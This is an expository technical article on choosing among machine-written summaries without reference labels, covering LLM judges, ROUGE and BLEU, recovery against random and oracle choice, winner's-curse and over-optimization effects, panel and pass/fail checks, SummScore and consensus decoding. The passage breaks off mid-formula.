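# Choosing among machine-written summaries with language models as judges and no reference labels

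## How a pipeline can choose a summary without a right answer

Automatic summarization uses a computer to shorten a document while keeping its important content. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do this from a plain instruction. They usually generate text with some randomness, so the same instruction can produce different summaries, some better than others. A generate-then-select pipeline takes advantage of this variation. One or more models, called generators, write several candidate summaries of the same document. A selector, which may be a simple rule or another language model, then chooses the one candidate that the reader will see.

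Researchers normally measure a summary's quality against a reference summary, which a person wrote for the same document and which counts as the right answer. A pipeline in everyday use has no reference summary, since anyone who already had a good summary would have little reason to generate another. Its selector has to be label-free, which means it chooses using only the source document and the candidates, without reference summaries or human ratings for the task.

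### Why reference summaries are scarce

Reading the document is a large part of the cost of a human-written summary. For *SQuALITY*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022) hired writers to summarize science fiction stories of 3,000 to 6,000 words, which took 20 to 40 minutes each to read. To spread that time, each writer produced five summaries per story, each answering a different question, which lowered the price to about $6 a summary. Legal work takes longer. According to *Multi-LexSum* (2022), a collection of expert summaries of civil rights lawsuits, an inexperienced law student needs one to two hours for a case in which little has happened. More developed cases take two to four hours, and an experienced attorney might spend ten or more on an unusually complex one.

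Reference summaries can be taken from existing text instead of written by hand, but they can be unreliable. XSum, a widely used news dataset, uses the first sentence of each article as its summary. Studies cited by Wang and colleagues found that 30 to 50% of such summaries contain facts that the rest of the article does not support. Asking people to rate machine summaries instead of writing their own also takes a lot of work. Lin estimated in *ROUGE* (2004) that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of one large research conference would take over 3,000 hours.

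A careful reference is still only one of many possible good summaries. Wang and colleagues asked four writers what the Crime Prevention Association does in one of the stories. One answer mentions the amateur cops who trail criminals, another the hospital treatment that offenders get instead of punishment, and a third the robot bartenders who keep customers from getting drunk. *References Matter* (2025) measured this kind of variation in three datasets where several people had summarized each document. On a common 0-to-100 measure of word overlap, human summaries of the same document scored on average only 25 to 29 against one another. As a result, measures that count matching words would often rank the same summarization systems differently if one plausible set of references were replaced with another.

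It is also unclear whether human summaries are better than machine-written ones. Three graduate students who rated summaries for *References Matter* chose any given human summary as the best of its group 9% of the time, compared with 11 to 17% for each of four language models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on material that included very long and multilingual documents. Annotators ranked the human summary above the model's in 66 to 90% of cases, depending on the model. The human summaries did better on informativeness and faithfulness to the source, while GPT-5.4 and Claude did better on coherence. The two studies used different texts and reference writers, so their results do not strictly conflict. But if the newer result holds, a selector that uses polish as its only criterion will ignore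 informativeness and faithfulness, where machine summaries still fall short.

### From one document to one summary

The pipeline first produces N candidate summaries. The simplest way is to run one model N times with its randomness increased. Ravaut, Joty and Chen (2022), in *Unsupervised Summarization Re-ranking*, drew 20 summaries per document from ChatGPT this way. With PEGASUS, an older summarization model, they used beam search, which keeps the 20 most probable word sequences it finds instead of drawing at random. A developer can also vary the prompt or explicitly ask for variety. For example, a prompt in *ShapE-GRPO* (2026), a method for training models to produce sets of answers, calls for exactly four distinct summaries of a scientific paper and states that only the best of the four will count. Another option is to have several models write one candidate each. Fang, Liu and colleagues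 (2024), in *Multi-LLM Text Summarization*, gave different models the same instruction to write about 160 words.

Next the selector has to compare the candidates. If it is an LLM judge, meaning a language model prompted to assess texts, the prompt can take more than one form. In pointwise scoring, the judge gives each candidate its own score, say from 0 to 100, and the highest score wins. This takes N calls to the model, one per candidate. But judges use such scales coarsely. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values, so two responses to the same prompt tied about two-thirds of the time. When the top candidates tie, the selector can only pick among them at random.

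In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two candidates and names the better one. On a matched set of 7,000 pairs, Landesberg found that this cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. It also takes more comparisons. Four candidates make six pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates. The number of comparisons doubles if the judge sees every pair in both orders, a common precaution because the verdict can depend on which text comes first. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) used this protocol in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* to compare four models' summaries of 200 news articles. Each judge received the article with two summaries, named the better one and rated how strongly it preferred it, which took 2,400 calls per judge. The pipeline then needs a rule for choosing one winner from the verdicts, such as counting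 wins, because a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

A judge can also take all N candidates in a single prompt and pick the best. *GenSelect* (2025) tried this on competition mathematics, where the candidates are worked solutions. With more than about 16 candidates, the text was too long for the model to take in at once, so the method switched to a knockout tournament between groups. Summaries are shorter than worked solutions, but the judge usually needs the source document in the prompt as well.

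The last step is to return the winner, unchanged.

### Kinds of selector, and two relatives

Label-free selectors fall into four families. Text-feature selectors compute simple properties of each candidate, such as its length, its repetitions and the words it shares with the source, and choose the candidate with the highest weighted total. Consensus selection, also called minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, chooses the candidate most similar to the others. A single LLM judge reads the candidates and chooses one using any of the formats just described. A panel combines the verdicts of several judges. For example, in one version of Fang and colleagues' pipeline, every model that wrote a summary also votes, and if no candidate gets a majority, the pipeline returns the summary written by a designated tie-breaker model.

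Earlier rerankers learned from reference summaries. Following SimCLS, a 2021 system, Ravaut, Joty and Chen (2022), in *SummaReranker*, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, trained models to predict which candidates would score best against a reference summary. Such a reranker needs no reference for a new document, but its training requires many. CNN/DailyMail, a news dataset that all three systems used, has about 287,000 training articles with summaries.

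*Towards Summary Candidates Fusion* (2022) combines whole candidates into a new summary instead of selecting one. Fusion could in principle join facts from different candidates, while a selector's output is never better than the best candidate. However, the fused summary needs its own check, and the gain may be small. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models asked to synthesize several answers often just copy one.

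### Grading the choice

Researchers who test a selector usually work with documents that have reference summaries. They keep the references out of the pipeline, let the selector choose a summary using its own signal, and then compare that summary with the reference to measure how good it is. Fang and colleagues graded their pipeline this way.

Choosing a summary and grading the choice are easy to confuse because the same formula can serve both purposes. SummScore, the text-feature selector of Ravaut and colleagues, includes ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, among its features and uses it to compare each candidate with the source document. It sets the weights of its features with a pseudo-reference, a machine-made stand-in for the missing reference, which in one version is the first three sentences of the article. Ravaut and colleagues use human summaries only for grading, when they apply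 ROUGE again to compare the chosen candidate with the human reference.

Lin defined ROUGE as recall, the share of the reference's words, or runs of consecutive words, that also appear in the candidate. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman" and the candidate is "police kill the gunman". Three of the reference's four words appear in the candidate, so ROUGE-1, which counts single words, is 3/4. Only one of its three word pairs appears, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 is 1/3. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts have in the same order, allowing gaps. Here that series is "police", "the", "gunman", so ROUGE-L is 3/4. The candidate "the gunman kill police" reverses the meaning but gets the same ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, and only its ROUGE-L drops, to 2/4. A good paraphrase such as "officers shot the attacker dead" can score lower than both candidates, because it shares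 only the word "the" with the reference.

*BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced a machine translation metric of the same name, based on precision. The metric counts the words or runs of words in the candidate that match a reference, then divides by the total number in the candidate. A word counts as a match only as many times as it occurs in a reference, so a candidate cannot score well by repeating "the". The standard version takes the geometric mean of the precisions for runs of one to four words and lowers the result if the candidate is shorter than the reference.

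Excess length lowers a summary's precision, even without a separate length penalty. Suppose the candidate reads "police killed the gunman outside the bank late on Tuesday". It contains every word of the reference, so its recall is 4/4. Only four of its ten words match, because the second "the" doesn't count, so its precision is 4/10. Recall alone would not penalise padding, so many papers report the F1 version of ROUGE, which balances recall against precision and here comes to 0.57. Under F1 or BLEU, a selector that favours long candidates can score lower even when every added sentence is accurate and useful.

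### Random choice, the oracle and recovery

A grade means little without a baseline and a ceiling to compare it with. The natural baseline is a random choice among the candidates. The ceiling is the oracle choice, the candidate that scores best on the grading measure, which researchers can identify only because they have the reference. For 20 PEGASUS summaries per article on CNN/DailyMail, Ravaut and colleagues report an average ROUGE-1 of 34.89 for a random candidate, 42.62 for the oracle choice and 26.64 for the worst candidate. When they pooled 60 candidates from a version of PEGASUS trained on the dataset, the oracle choice reached 57.70, against 44.23 for the summary the model would normally have returned. These ceilings are somewhat inflated, because the oracle choice is the candidate closest to one person's wording, and a different candidate might have scored best against another good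 reference.

Recovery expresses a selector's success as a share of the gain on offer. In Landesberg's definition it is

recovery = (selector's average quality − random average) / (oracle's average quality − random average)

A selector no better than chance has a recovery of 0%, and one that always matches the oracle has 100%. In the PEGASUS case, keeping the summary with the highest model probability gives a ROUGE-1 of 35.47, which is a recovery of 0.58 / 7.73, or about 7.5%.

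An invented example shows the arithmetic for a single document, a town's notice that a bridge will close for repairs. There are four candidate summaries, and the example assumes their true quality is known, on a scale from 0 to 1, although it usually isn't in practice.

| Candidate | Content | Quality | Recovery if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reason, dates and detour | 0.80 | 100% |
| B | Reason and dates, no detour | 0.70 | 43% |
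| C | Reason only | 0.60 | −14% |
| D | Wrong reopening date | 0.40 | −129% |

Choosing at random gives an average score of (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.625. The oracle chooses A, a gain of 0.175 over random choice. A selector that picks B, the second best, gains 0.075, so its recovery is 0.075 / 0.175, or about 43%. Most of that gain comes from avoiding D.

Choosing the second-best candidate can be worse than choosing at random. Landesberg gives an example with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, where the random average is about 0.74. A selector that took the second best would deliver 0.70, a recovery of −27%. Over a whole test set, the formula averages the qualities before dividing, so the documents whose candidates differ most in quality count most in the result.

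## Theory: what a selector can gain and how its errors reach the summary

Researchers can measure recovery only after grading a selector's choices, but a simple statistical model predicts it from one property of the judge, the within-document correlation. This is how closely the judge's scores track quality among candidate summaries of the same document. Landesberg and *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a paper on choosing between machine-learning programs, both derive this result. Geneticists call the formula the breeder's equation and use it to predict how much a trait will change when a farmer breeds only from selected animals.

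### The normal model of selection

Let one generator write N candidates independently. Their qualities follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with average μ and standard deviation σ, which measures the spread in quality. The judge's scores also follow a bell curve, and their correlation with quality is r. Write Z for a candidate's score, counted in standard deviations above the average score. When two quantities are jointly normal, the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line:

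expected quality = μ + r × σ × Z

If r is 0.5, a candidate that scores two standard deviations above average is typically only one standard deviation better. The selector takes the candidate with the largest Z. The largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution has a known average, e(N), which is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen. Therefore

expected gain over random choice = r × σ × e(N)

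The oracle choice is equivalent to a judge with r = 1, so its expected gain is σ × e(N). Dividing the judge's expected gain by the oracle's gives recovery = r. The number of candidates, N, and the spread, σ, cancel out of recovery, but they still affect how much quality improves. When all the candidates are about equally good, even a perfect judge can improve quality only slightly. In an original calculation with invented inputs, r is 0.5 and the spread is 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing among four summaries then raises quality by about 0.05, and choosing among sixteen raises it by about 0.09.

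Many studies report how often a judge names the better of two candidates instead of a correlation. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* converts one into the other with the formula

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

A judge that is right about two-thirds of the time has an r of 0.5. The paper compares an LLM judge of programs, with a reported accuracy of 61.5%, to a selector trained on the results of running programs, with an accuracy of 79.4%. These accuracies correspond to correlations of 0.35 and 0.80. In the normal model, the weaker judge needs 907 candidates to match what the stronger one gains from eight, because e(N) grows so slowly.

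### What the model leaves out

In the model, r and σ are the same for every document. If they vary, recovery over a whole test set is an average of the documents' correlations r, each weighted by that document's spread σ. A judge that works well only where the candidates barely differ will therefore recover little.

The model also assumes normal distributions, and a few disastrous candidates are enough to break that assumption. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test questions. Some rewrites were catastrophic. They then scored the same rewrites on separate questions to see how much of a winner's measured advantage was real. Across nine settings, the normal model predicted the real share with an average error of 0.064, compared with 0.034 when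 they used the actual distribution of effects. The normal model overstated the judge's reliability where extreme effects were common. Summaries may well behave the same way if most candidates for a document are close in quality and a few contain a serious mistake.

Finally, the model leaves out ties. When the judge picks at random among tied top candidates, the expected quality is the group's average, not that of its best member. In the extreme case, the judge only sorts candidates into above and below average. The upper half of a bell curve averages 0.80 and the lower half −0.80. With four candidates, at least one lands in the upper half 15 times out of 16, so e(4) = 1.03 shrinks to 0.80 × (15/16 − 1/16) = 0.70. By this calculation, which is original, the loss from coarse scores grows with the pool, and the judge keeps 68% of its recovery with four candidates but 45% with sixteen.

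When Landesberg simulated less extreme rounding, recovery fell from 57.6% with continuous scores to 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. Twenty levels would reduce recovery only slightly if a judge spread its scores over them. But two-thirds of GPT-5's pairs tied, though only 5% would have if it had used its 20 values equally often and independently. Its scores for the same prompt bunch together, and Landesberg gives ties as one reason why measured recovery was 21% rather than the 27% predicted from the correlation.

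### Why the winning score is too high

Selection also distorts the evidence that it worked, because the winning candidate's score reflects luck as well as quality. The luck disappears when someone measures the candidate's quality again, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

To illustrate the size of the effect in the same model, let each score be the true quality plus an independent error, with invented variances of 1 for quality and 3 for error. The scores then have a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and r is 1/2. The best of four candidates scores 2 × 1.03 = 2.06 above average, but its quality is only 0.5 × 1.03 = 0.51 above average. A developer who compared judge scores before and after selection would report four times the real gain.

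In Hu and Tang's experiments, the curse was about as large as predicted on average. They measured it on rewrites that the system accepted in its first round, before it had reused any test questions. With 16 questions, the measured improvement exceeded the real one by an average of 9.1 percentage points, close to the 9.0 their formula predicted. With 256 questions, the excess was 0.1 points, compared with a predicted 1.3. In individual settings the prediction was off by several points, so the formula is more reliable for the average bias than for any single result.

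### The best single generator as a rival

One model usually writes better than another, so the quality of candidates from different models does not follow a single bell curve. Random choice is a weak baseline here because it uses the worse model's summary as often as the better one's. A developer who knows which model is better can use it every time, with one call per summary and no judge.

Suppose model A's summaries beat model B's by 1 unit on average, and the difference D varies between documents with a standard deviation of 1. These inputs are invented and the results are original calculations. A perfect selector switches to B only when D is negative, which happens for 16% of documents, and gains the size of the difference each time. Averaged over all documents, its gain over always using A is

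φ(1) − Φ(−1) = 0.242 − 0.159 = 0.083

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. Even a perfect selector gains little, because B is seldom better and usually not by much.

Now let the judge see T, which is D plus an error with variance 3. T has an average of 1, a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The selector switches to B whenever T is negative, which now happens for Φ(−0.5), or 31%, of documents. Only a quarter of the variance in T comes from D, so the expected value of D for a given T is 1 + (T − 1)/4. Averaging this over the documents where T is negative gives the loss from switching:

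Φ(−0.5) − (2/4) × φ(0.5) = 0.309 − 0.176 = 0.133

The pipeline runs two generators and a judge, but its summaries are 0.13 units worse than those from A alone. It looks good compared with random choice, which is 0.50 below A. The selector beats random choice by 0.37 and the oracle beats it by 0.58, so the selector recovers 63% of the oracle's gain.

In this example, the judge's verdict T needs a correlation of about 0.75 with the true difference for selection to do as well as always using A. This judge's correlation is only 0.5, so always using A is better. If A's average lead were half as large, the required correlation would be about 0.52, and if the two generators were equally good on average, any correlation above zero would help. Selection is most useful when the generators are close in average quality but their relative quality varies from document to document.

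One remedy is to require a clear lead before switching. Hu and Tang give the rule for replacing a current version with a challenger that is usually worse:

required lead = challenger's average deficit × error variance / variance of the true difference

Here the threshold is 1 × 3 / 1 = 3. Switching to B only when the judge puts it ahead by more than 3 units turns the loss into a gain of 0.004, which is too small to justify the extra calls. The rule also needs three quantities a developer can learn only from graded examples. In Hu and Tang's complete runs, a version of the rule did no better than accepting the highest scorer. However, those runs reused the same test questions over many rounds, and errors over several steps can interact in ways the formula does not cover.

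Real generators also tend to fail on the same inputs, which reduces what a selector can gain. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, studied 128 competition mathematics problems that Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B had each attempted many times. The models' per-problem success rates had a correlation of 0.80. An estimate that assumed independent failures predicted a gain of 5 percentage points from mixing the models, but the actual gain was 1.6.

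### Why adding judges stops helping

A panel can reduce a judge's error by averaging several scores. Let each of J judges report the true quality plus an error with variance v, and let the errors of any two judges have correlation c. The average of the J errors contains J variances of size v and J(J − 1) covariances of size c × v, all divided by J². This simplifies to

remaining error variance = v × (c + (1 − c)/J)

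Adding judges shrinks only the second term, and the shared part, v × c, stays the same however large the panel is. If quality has a variance of 1, the panel's correlation with quality is 1 / √(1 + remaining error variance). The table gives original calculations for v = 3.

| Judges | r if c = 0 | r if c = 0.3 | r if c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
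| 16 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

At c = 0.6, four judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and no number of them can match two independent ones. A preference common to all the judges, such as one for longer summaries, belongs to the shared part, so averaging does not remove it.

The overlap between judges' errors has to be measured, and on some tasks it is large. Iyengar used recorded verdicts from eight LLM judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Replacing a single verdict with the majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. Final accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. The judges' mistakes overlapped less on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science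 questions. There, using nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised final accuracy by 1.2 points with four candidate answers and 4.8 points with 64.

A majority vote can do harm because it amplifies whatever most judges believe about a candidate. Iyengar proves that, with many candidates, voting lowers the share of correct answers among the accepted ones exactly when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances. A panel that works on one kind of document may therefore fail on another where the mistakes are more convincing.

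Consensus selection has a similar floor, set by the candidates instead of the judges. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on how far its choice falls short of the text most similar, on average, to what people would write. One part of the bound shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about four times as many. Another part depends on the distance between the model's texts and human texts, and more samples do not reduce it. If a model usually omits the same important fact, the consensus summary will omit it too. Errors in the similarity measure raise the floor further.

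The bound's form is more useful than its numerical value. One of its terms is 36 × √(d log d) / n, where n is the number of samples and d is the number of dimensions in the numerical representation of a text. At the common size of 768 dimensions, this term is about 2,600/n, or about 160 for a pipeline with 16 candidates. The shortfall cannot exceed 1 on the scale the proof uses, so the bound gives no numerical guarantee for such a pipeline.

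### Pass/fail checks and their ceiling

Some properties are better judged with a yes-or-no verdict than with a score. For example, a summary with a wrong date is unfaithful to its source, however well it reads. Suppose a share p of the candidates is faithful. A faithfulness check accepts faithful summaries at a rate t, the true acceptance rate, and unfaithful ones at a rate f, the false acceptance rate. The pipeline returns one of the accepted summaries at random.

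The chance that a candidate is both faithful and accepted is a = p × t. The chance of acceptance overall is s = p × t + (1 − p) × f. Any accepted candidate is faithful with probability a/s, no matter how many others there are. The pipeline comes up empty only if the check rejects all N candidates, which has probability (1 − s)^N. Iyengar's success formula for a single generator follows:

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

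As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches the ceiling a/s. With the invented values p = 0.6, t = 0.9 and f = 0.4, a is 0.54 and s is 0.70, so the ceiling is 0.77. A summarization pipeline would probably return a summary even if every candidate failed the check. If it then picks a rejected candidate at random, the share of faithful summaries rises from 60% with one candidate to 72% with two and almost 77% with four, after which more candidates add very little.

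Only better generators or better checks can raise the ceiling. In this original example, halving the false acceptance rate to 0.2 raises it to 0.87, while accepting every faithful summary raises it only to 0.79. This suggests that a strict check suits a pipeline with many candidates, because wrongly rejecting a good one does little harm when others remain. In a related result, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) prove in *T1* that when a generator is right half the time, a check that is better at rejecting wrong outputs improves the final choice for every N of two or more. Their system first discards candidates that fail a check with a tool, such as running code to test a calculation, and then scores the rest. A summarization pipeline could likewise check faithfulness first and have a judge rank the remaining summaries.

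These formulas apply to one document at a time, and averages can hide documents that the generator never gets right. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B solved the average mathematics problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct solution 96% of the time. They actually did so 61% of the time, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Likewise, if every candidate summary of a document contains the same mistake, no selector can avoid it.

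The false acceptance rate may also rise when the generator improves. Iyengar compared 17 models on a set of programming exercises, using basic tests as the check and more thorough tests to determine which programs were actually correct. Of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, 1.5% passed the basic tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o. If better summarizers likewise make mistakes that are harder to spot, a developer who changes the generator cannot assume that the old ceiling still holds.

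A summary can also be partly right, which makes a single verdict hard to define. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for questions about medical images by checking individual claims. One check can support some candidates and count against others, but checking a claim that all the leading candidates make will not change which of them wins, even if the claim is false. Zhang, Fang and colleagues also prove that the gain from such checks is limited by how much information the checks add to what the selector already had.

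### When more candidates make the summary worse

In the normal model, a larger N never lowers expected quality, and a ceiling only stops quality from rising. But choosing the highest-scoring candidate can give worse results as the pool grows, which is called over-optimization or reward hacking.

A judge's errors harm selection when they favour a particular kind of bad candidate, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one. Not every error does this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a judge that adds the same amount to every score and so still ranks the candidates perfectly.

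In this example, an original calculation with made-up inputs, 2% of summaries include an invented detail that makes them seem more informative, and the judge always scores such a summary highest. For the other summaries, the normal model holds with r = 0.5. The table gives quality in standard deviations from the average unflawed summary, and a flawed summary has a quality of −3.

| Candidates | Chance that a flawed summary wins | Expected quality of the winner |
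|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | −0.06 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.15 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.24 |
| 8 | 15% | 0.16 |
| 16 | 28% | −0.19 |

With up to four candidates, the benefit of choosing among ordinary summaries outweighs the growing risk. With 16, the selected summary is worse than one chosen at random, even though its score is higher than with fewer candidates. A developer who tested the pipeline with only four candidates would see the improvement but not the decline.

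Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out when such a decline is possible. They rank all the candidates a generator could write by the judge's score and plot the average true quality at each rank. The winner from a larger pool tends to come from nearer the top of this ranking. With 64 candidates, about half the winners come from the top 1% of scores. Expected quality can fall as the pool size N grows only if the curve falls somewhere as scores rise. A downturn confined to the top 1% has little effect until N approaches 100, so testing with a small pool cannot show that a larger one is safe.

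Whether the curve turns down depends on how common very large errors are, because an extremely high score can come from high quality or from a large error in the candidate's favour. When errors follow a bell curve, extreme ones are so rare that a higher score still indicates higher quality, and selection keeps improving. With Laplace errors, which are extreme more often, quality levels off. When extreme errors are more common still, a very high score carries almost no information about quality, and the winner ends up no better than average. These results assume that quality has an upper and a lower limit and that errors are equally large for good and bad candidates. If the judge is least consistent on bad candidates, even bell-curve errors can make the result worse than random choice. This could happen with a judge that scores plain, accurate summaries consistently but sometimes overrates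 a fluent, inaccurate one.

Gui and colleagues then looked for declines in real data. They tested 13 reward models, models trained to score texts, on five tasks with 32 responses to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on a programming task, the responses with the highest scores were worse than average. For one reward model, the share of correct programs peaked with two candidates and was 5.9 points lower with 32. For three others, choosing from any pool of more than one candidate gave worse results than using a single candidate, and their largest losses ranged from 7.6 to 17.1 points. The other four tasks had no such failures, but none of the five was summarization.

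Ordinary accuracy at ranking pairs of responses was about as good as the new measure at identifying the cases where a smaller N would help. This suggests that a developer may not need a special test to find a risky judge, but both measures require graded responses.

Best-of-N selection goes back at least to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a 2020 paper that Gui and colleagues cite for the method. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed that the gap between a reward model's score and true quality grows predictably as a system optimizes the score harder. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says that for a broad class of selection methods, true quality inevitably improves at first and then declines. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) supports a weaker conclusion. Under its assumptions, true quality either keeps moving in one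 direction as the pool grows or changes direction once, so there is at most one best pool size. Finding that size requires graded examples, which a label-free pipeline does not have.

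## Tests against references: choosing by text features or by agreement

A selector can work without an LLM judge by measuring how closely each candidate summary matches the source document or the other candidates. Researchers have tested both approaches on datasets with reference summaries, so their gains can be compared with those of random choice and the oracle.

### How SummScore rates a candidate

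SummScore, the selector that Ravaut and colleagues introduced in 2022, scores each candidate with a weighted average of eight measures. Six compare the candidate with the source document. ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and BLEU count shared words and phrases. BERTScore, BARTScore and BLEURT use small language models to detect similar meaning in different words. BERTScore, for example, represents each word in context as a list of numbers, then measures how close the candidate's lists are to the document's.

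The seventh number, diversity, penalises repetition. It is the share of distinct items among the candidate's words, word pairs and three-word runs, averaged over the three. In "the bridge closes and the bridge reopens", five of seven words, five of six pairs and all five three-word runs are distinct, so diversity is 0.85. The eighth number is for length:

length score = 1 / max(1, |candidate's length − target length|)

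A candidate within one word of the target scores 1, and one that misses it by ten words scores 0.1.

The weights add up to 1. To set them, SummScore builds a pseudo-reference for each of up to 1,000 documents from the document's own sentences. It then tries different weights and keeps those that select the candidates with the highest ROUGE against the pseudo-references.

Ravaut and colleagues tried five kinds of pseudo-reference. One is the first three sentences of the document, called LEAD-3, which suits news because journalists usually put the main facts first. Another is three random sentences. The other three use the 30% of sentences that overlap most with the rest of the document, as measured by ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 or ROUGE-L.

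### Whether human summaries leak into the selector

The length target probably comes from human summaries. Ravaut and colleagues define it as the "average summary length on the given dataset" without specifying whose summaries they average, but their description of the datasets lists the average length of the human summaries. If so, SummScore is not strictly label-free, but it takes only one number per dataset from the labels, and that number has little effect. The search gave length a weight of zero in six of the eight best-performing combinations of model and dataset, and weights of 0.025 and 0.075 in the other two. Choosing among PEGASUS's summaries by length alone gave an average ROUGE of 18.50 across the four datasets, compared with 18.46 for choosing the summary to which the model assigned the highest probability.

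The choice of pseudo-reference is a larger leak. Ravaut and colleagues report gains of up to 7.27% for PEGASUS and 6.86% for ChatGPT, but these come from whichever of the five versions scored best against the test's human summaries. A developer without references could not have identified that version. The table shows the relative gain in average ROUGE for LEAD-3 and the range across all five versions. The baseline is PEGASUS's most probable summary or ChatGPT's first one, and each pool has 20 candidates.

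| Dataset | PEGASUS, LEAD-3 | PEGASUS, all versions | ChatGPT, LEAD-3 | ChatGPT, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 5.2% | 0.9 to 5.2% | 4.2% | −0.9 to 4.2% |
| XSum (one-sentence news summaries) | 5.2% | 1.5 to 5.2% | −10.3% | −10.9 to −10.3% |
| WikiHow (instructions) | 3.2% | 3.2 to 4.4% | 1.9% | 1.8 to 2.7% |
| SAMSum (chat conversations) | 7.3% | 6.0 to 7.3% | 6.4% | 5.7 to 6.9% |

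A developer who always used LEAD-3 would have kept most of the reported gains. On CNN/DailyMail, always using the most central sentences would have produced a gain of about 1% with PEGASUS and a slight loss with ChatGPT.

### What SummScore gained and what it missed

For PEGASUS on CNN/DailyMail, SummScore's choices with LEAD-3 have an average ROUGE-1 of 36.92. Measured against random choice and the oracle, its recovery is

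(36.92 − 34.89) / (42.62 − 34.89) = 2.03 / 7.73 = 26%

This is more than three times the 7.5% recovered by keeping the most probable summary. Recovery is similar on the other two measures, at 25% for ROUGE-2 and 26% for ROUGE-L. In the normal model, a selector that recovers 26% picks the better of two candidates about 58% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because candidates from beam search are not independent.

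About three-quarters of the measured headroom remains. No label-free selector could capture all of it, since the oracle uses the wording of one person's reference summary. But some of the missed gain comes from poor choices. SummScore selected the oracle's candidate for 15% of the articles, compared with 5% expected by chance, but it also selected the worst candidate for 5%, no less often than chance. On the other three datasets, it selected PEGASUS's worst candidate 7 to 8% of the time, so its gains came from finding good summaries more often, not from avoiding the worst ones.

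With ChatGPT on XSum, choosing by text features lowered ROUGE-1 from 30.48 to 27.97. SummScore selected the worst candidate for 12.5% of articles and the oracle's candidate for only 1.8%. Ravaut and colleagues suspect that sentences taken from the article are too different from XSum's very condensed summaries to serve as pseudo-references. They think PEGASUS didn't have this problem because its summaries were much worse to begin with.

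Length probably contributed, since SummScore picked the longest of ChatGPT's 20 candidates for 23% of the XSum articles. Scoring summaries by their overlap with a long document tends to reward length. A 60-word summary copied entirely from a 600-word article has perfect precision but a recall of 0.10, for an F1 of 0.18. Copying 90 words raises F1 to 0.26. On WikiHow, where SummScore gave word overlap most of the weight, it chose PEGASUS's longest candidate 64% of the time. Guo and Vosoughi found in *Length Does Matter* that most summarization metrics favour longer summaries even after accounting for other factors.

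A simpler selector achieves most of SummScore's gain. Averaged over the four datasets, SummScore raised PEGASUS's ROUGE by 1.02 points over the most probable summary. Choosing the candidate with the highest BERTScore against the source raised it by 0.83 points, and weighting all eight features equally raised it by 0.72. Choosing by diversity alone lowered it by 1.74 points, perhaps because this favors very short summaries, which repeat little.

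A larger pool of candidates helped SummScore, with diminishing returns. On CNN/DailyMail, its average ROUGE was 27.46 with five candidates, 28.01 with ten and 28.38 with twenty. Pooling 60 candidates from three generation methods raised it only to 28.59. There was no sign of over-optimization in this range.

Human readers also preferred SummScore's choices, though the test was small. Three graduate students compared these choices with PEGASUS's most probable summaries for 50 news articles. On average, they found SummScore's choice more informative for 20.7 articles and the most probable summary more informative for 11.3, with ties for the rest. For factual consistency, the split was 19.3 to 14.7, a difference no larger than the variation between the students.

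### The consensus formula

Consensus selection asks how well a candidate agrees with other summaries of the same document. Jinnai and Ariu (2024), in *Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, start from an ideal selector, which would choose the candidate most similar, on average, to the texts people would write. Nobody has those texts, so the selector uses samples from the model as pseudo-references:

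chosen summary = the h in H with the largest (1/|R|) × Σ u(h, y), summed over every y in R

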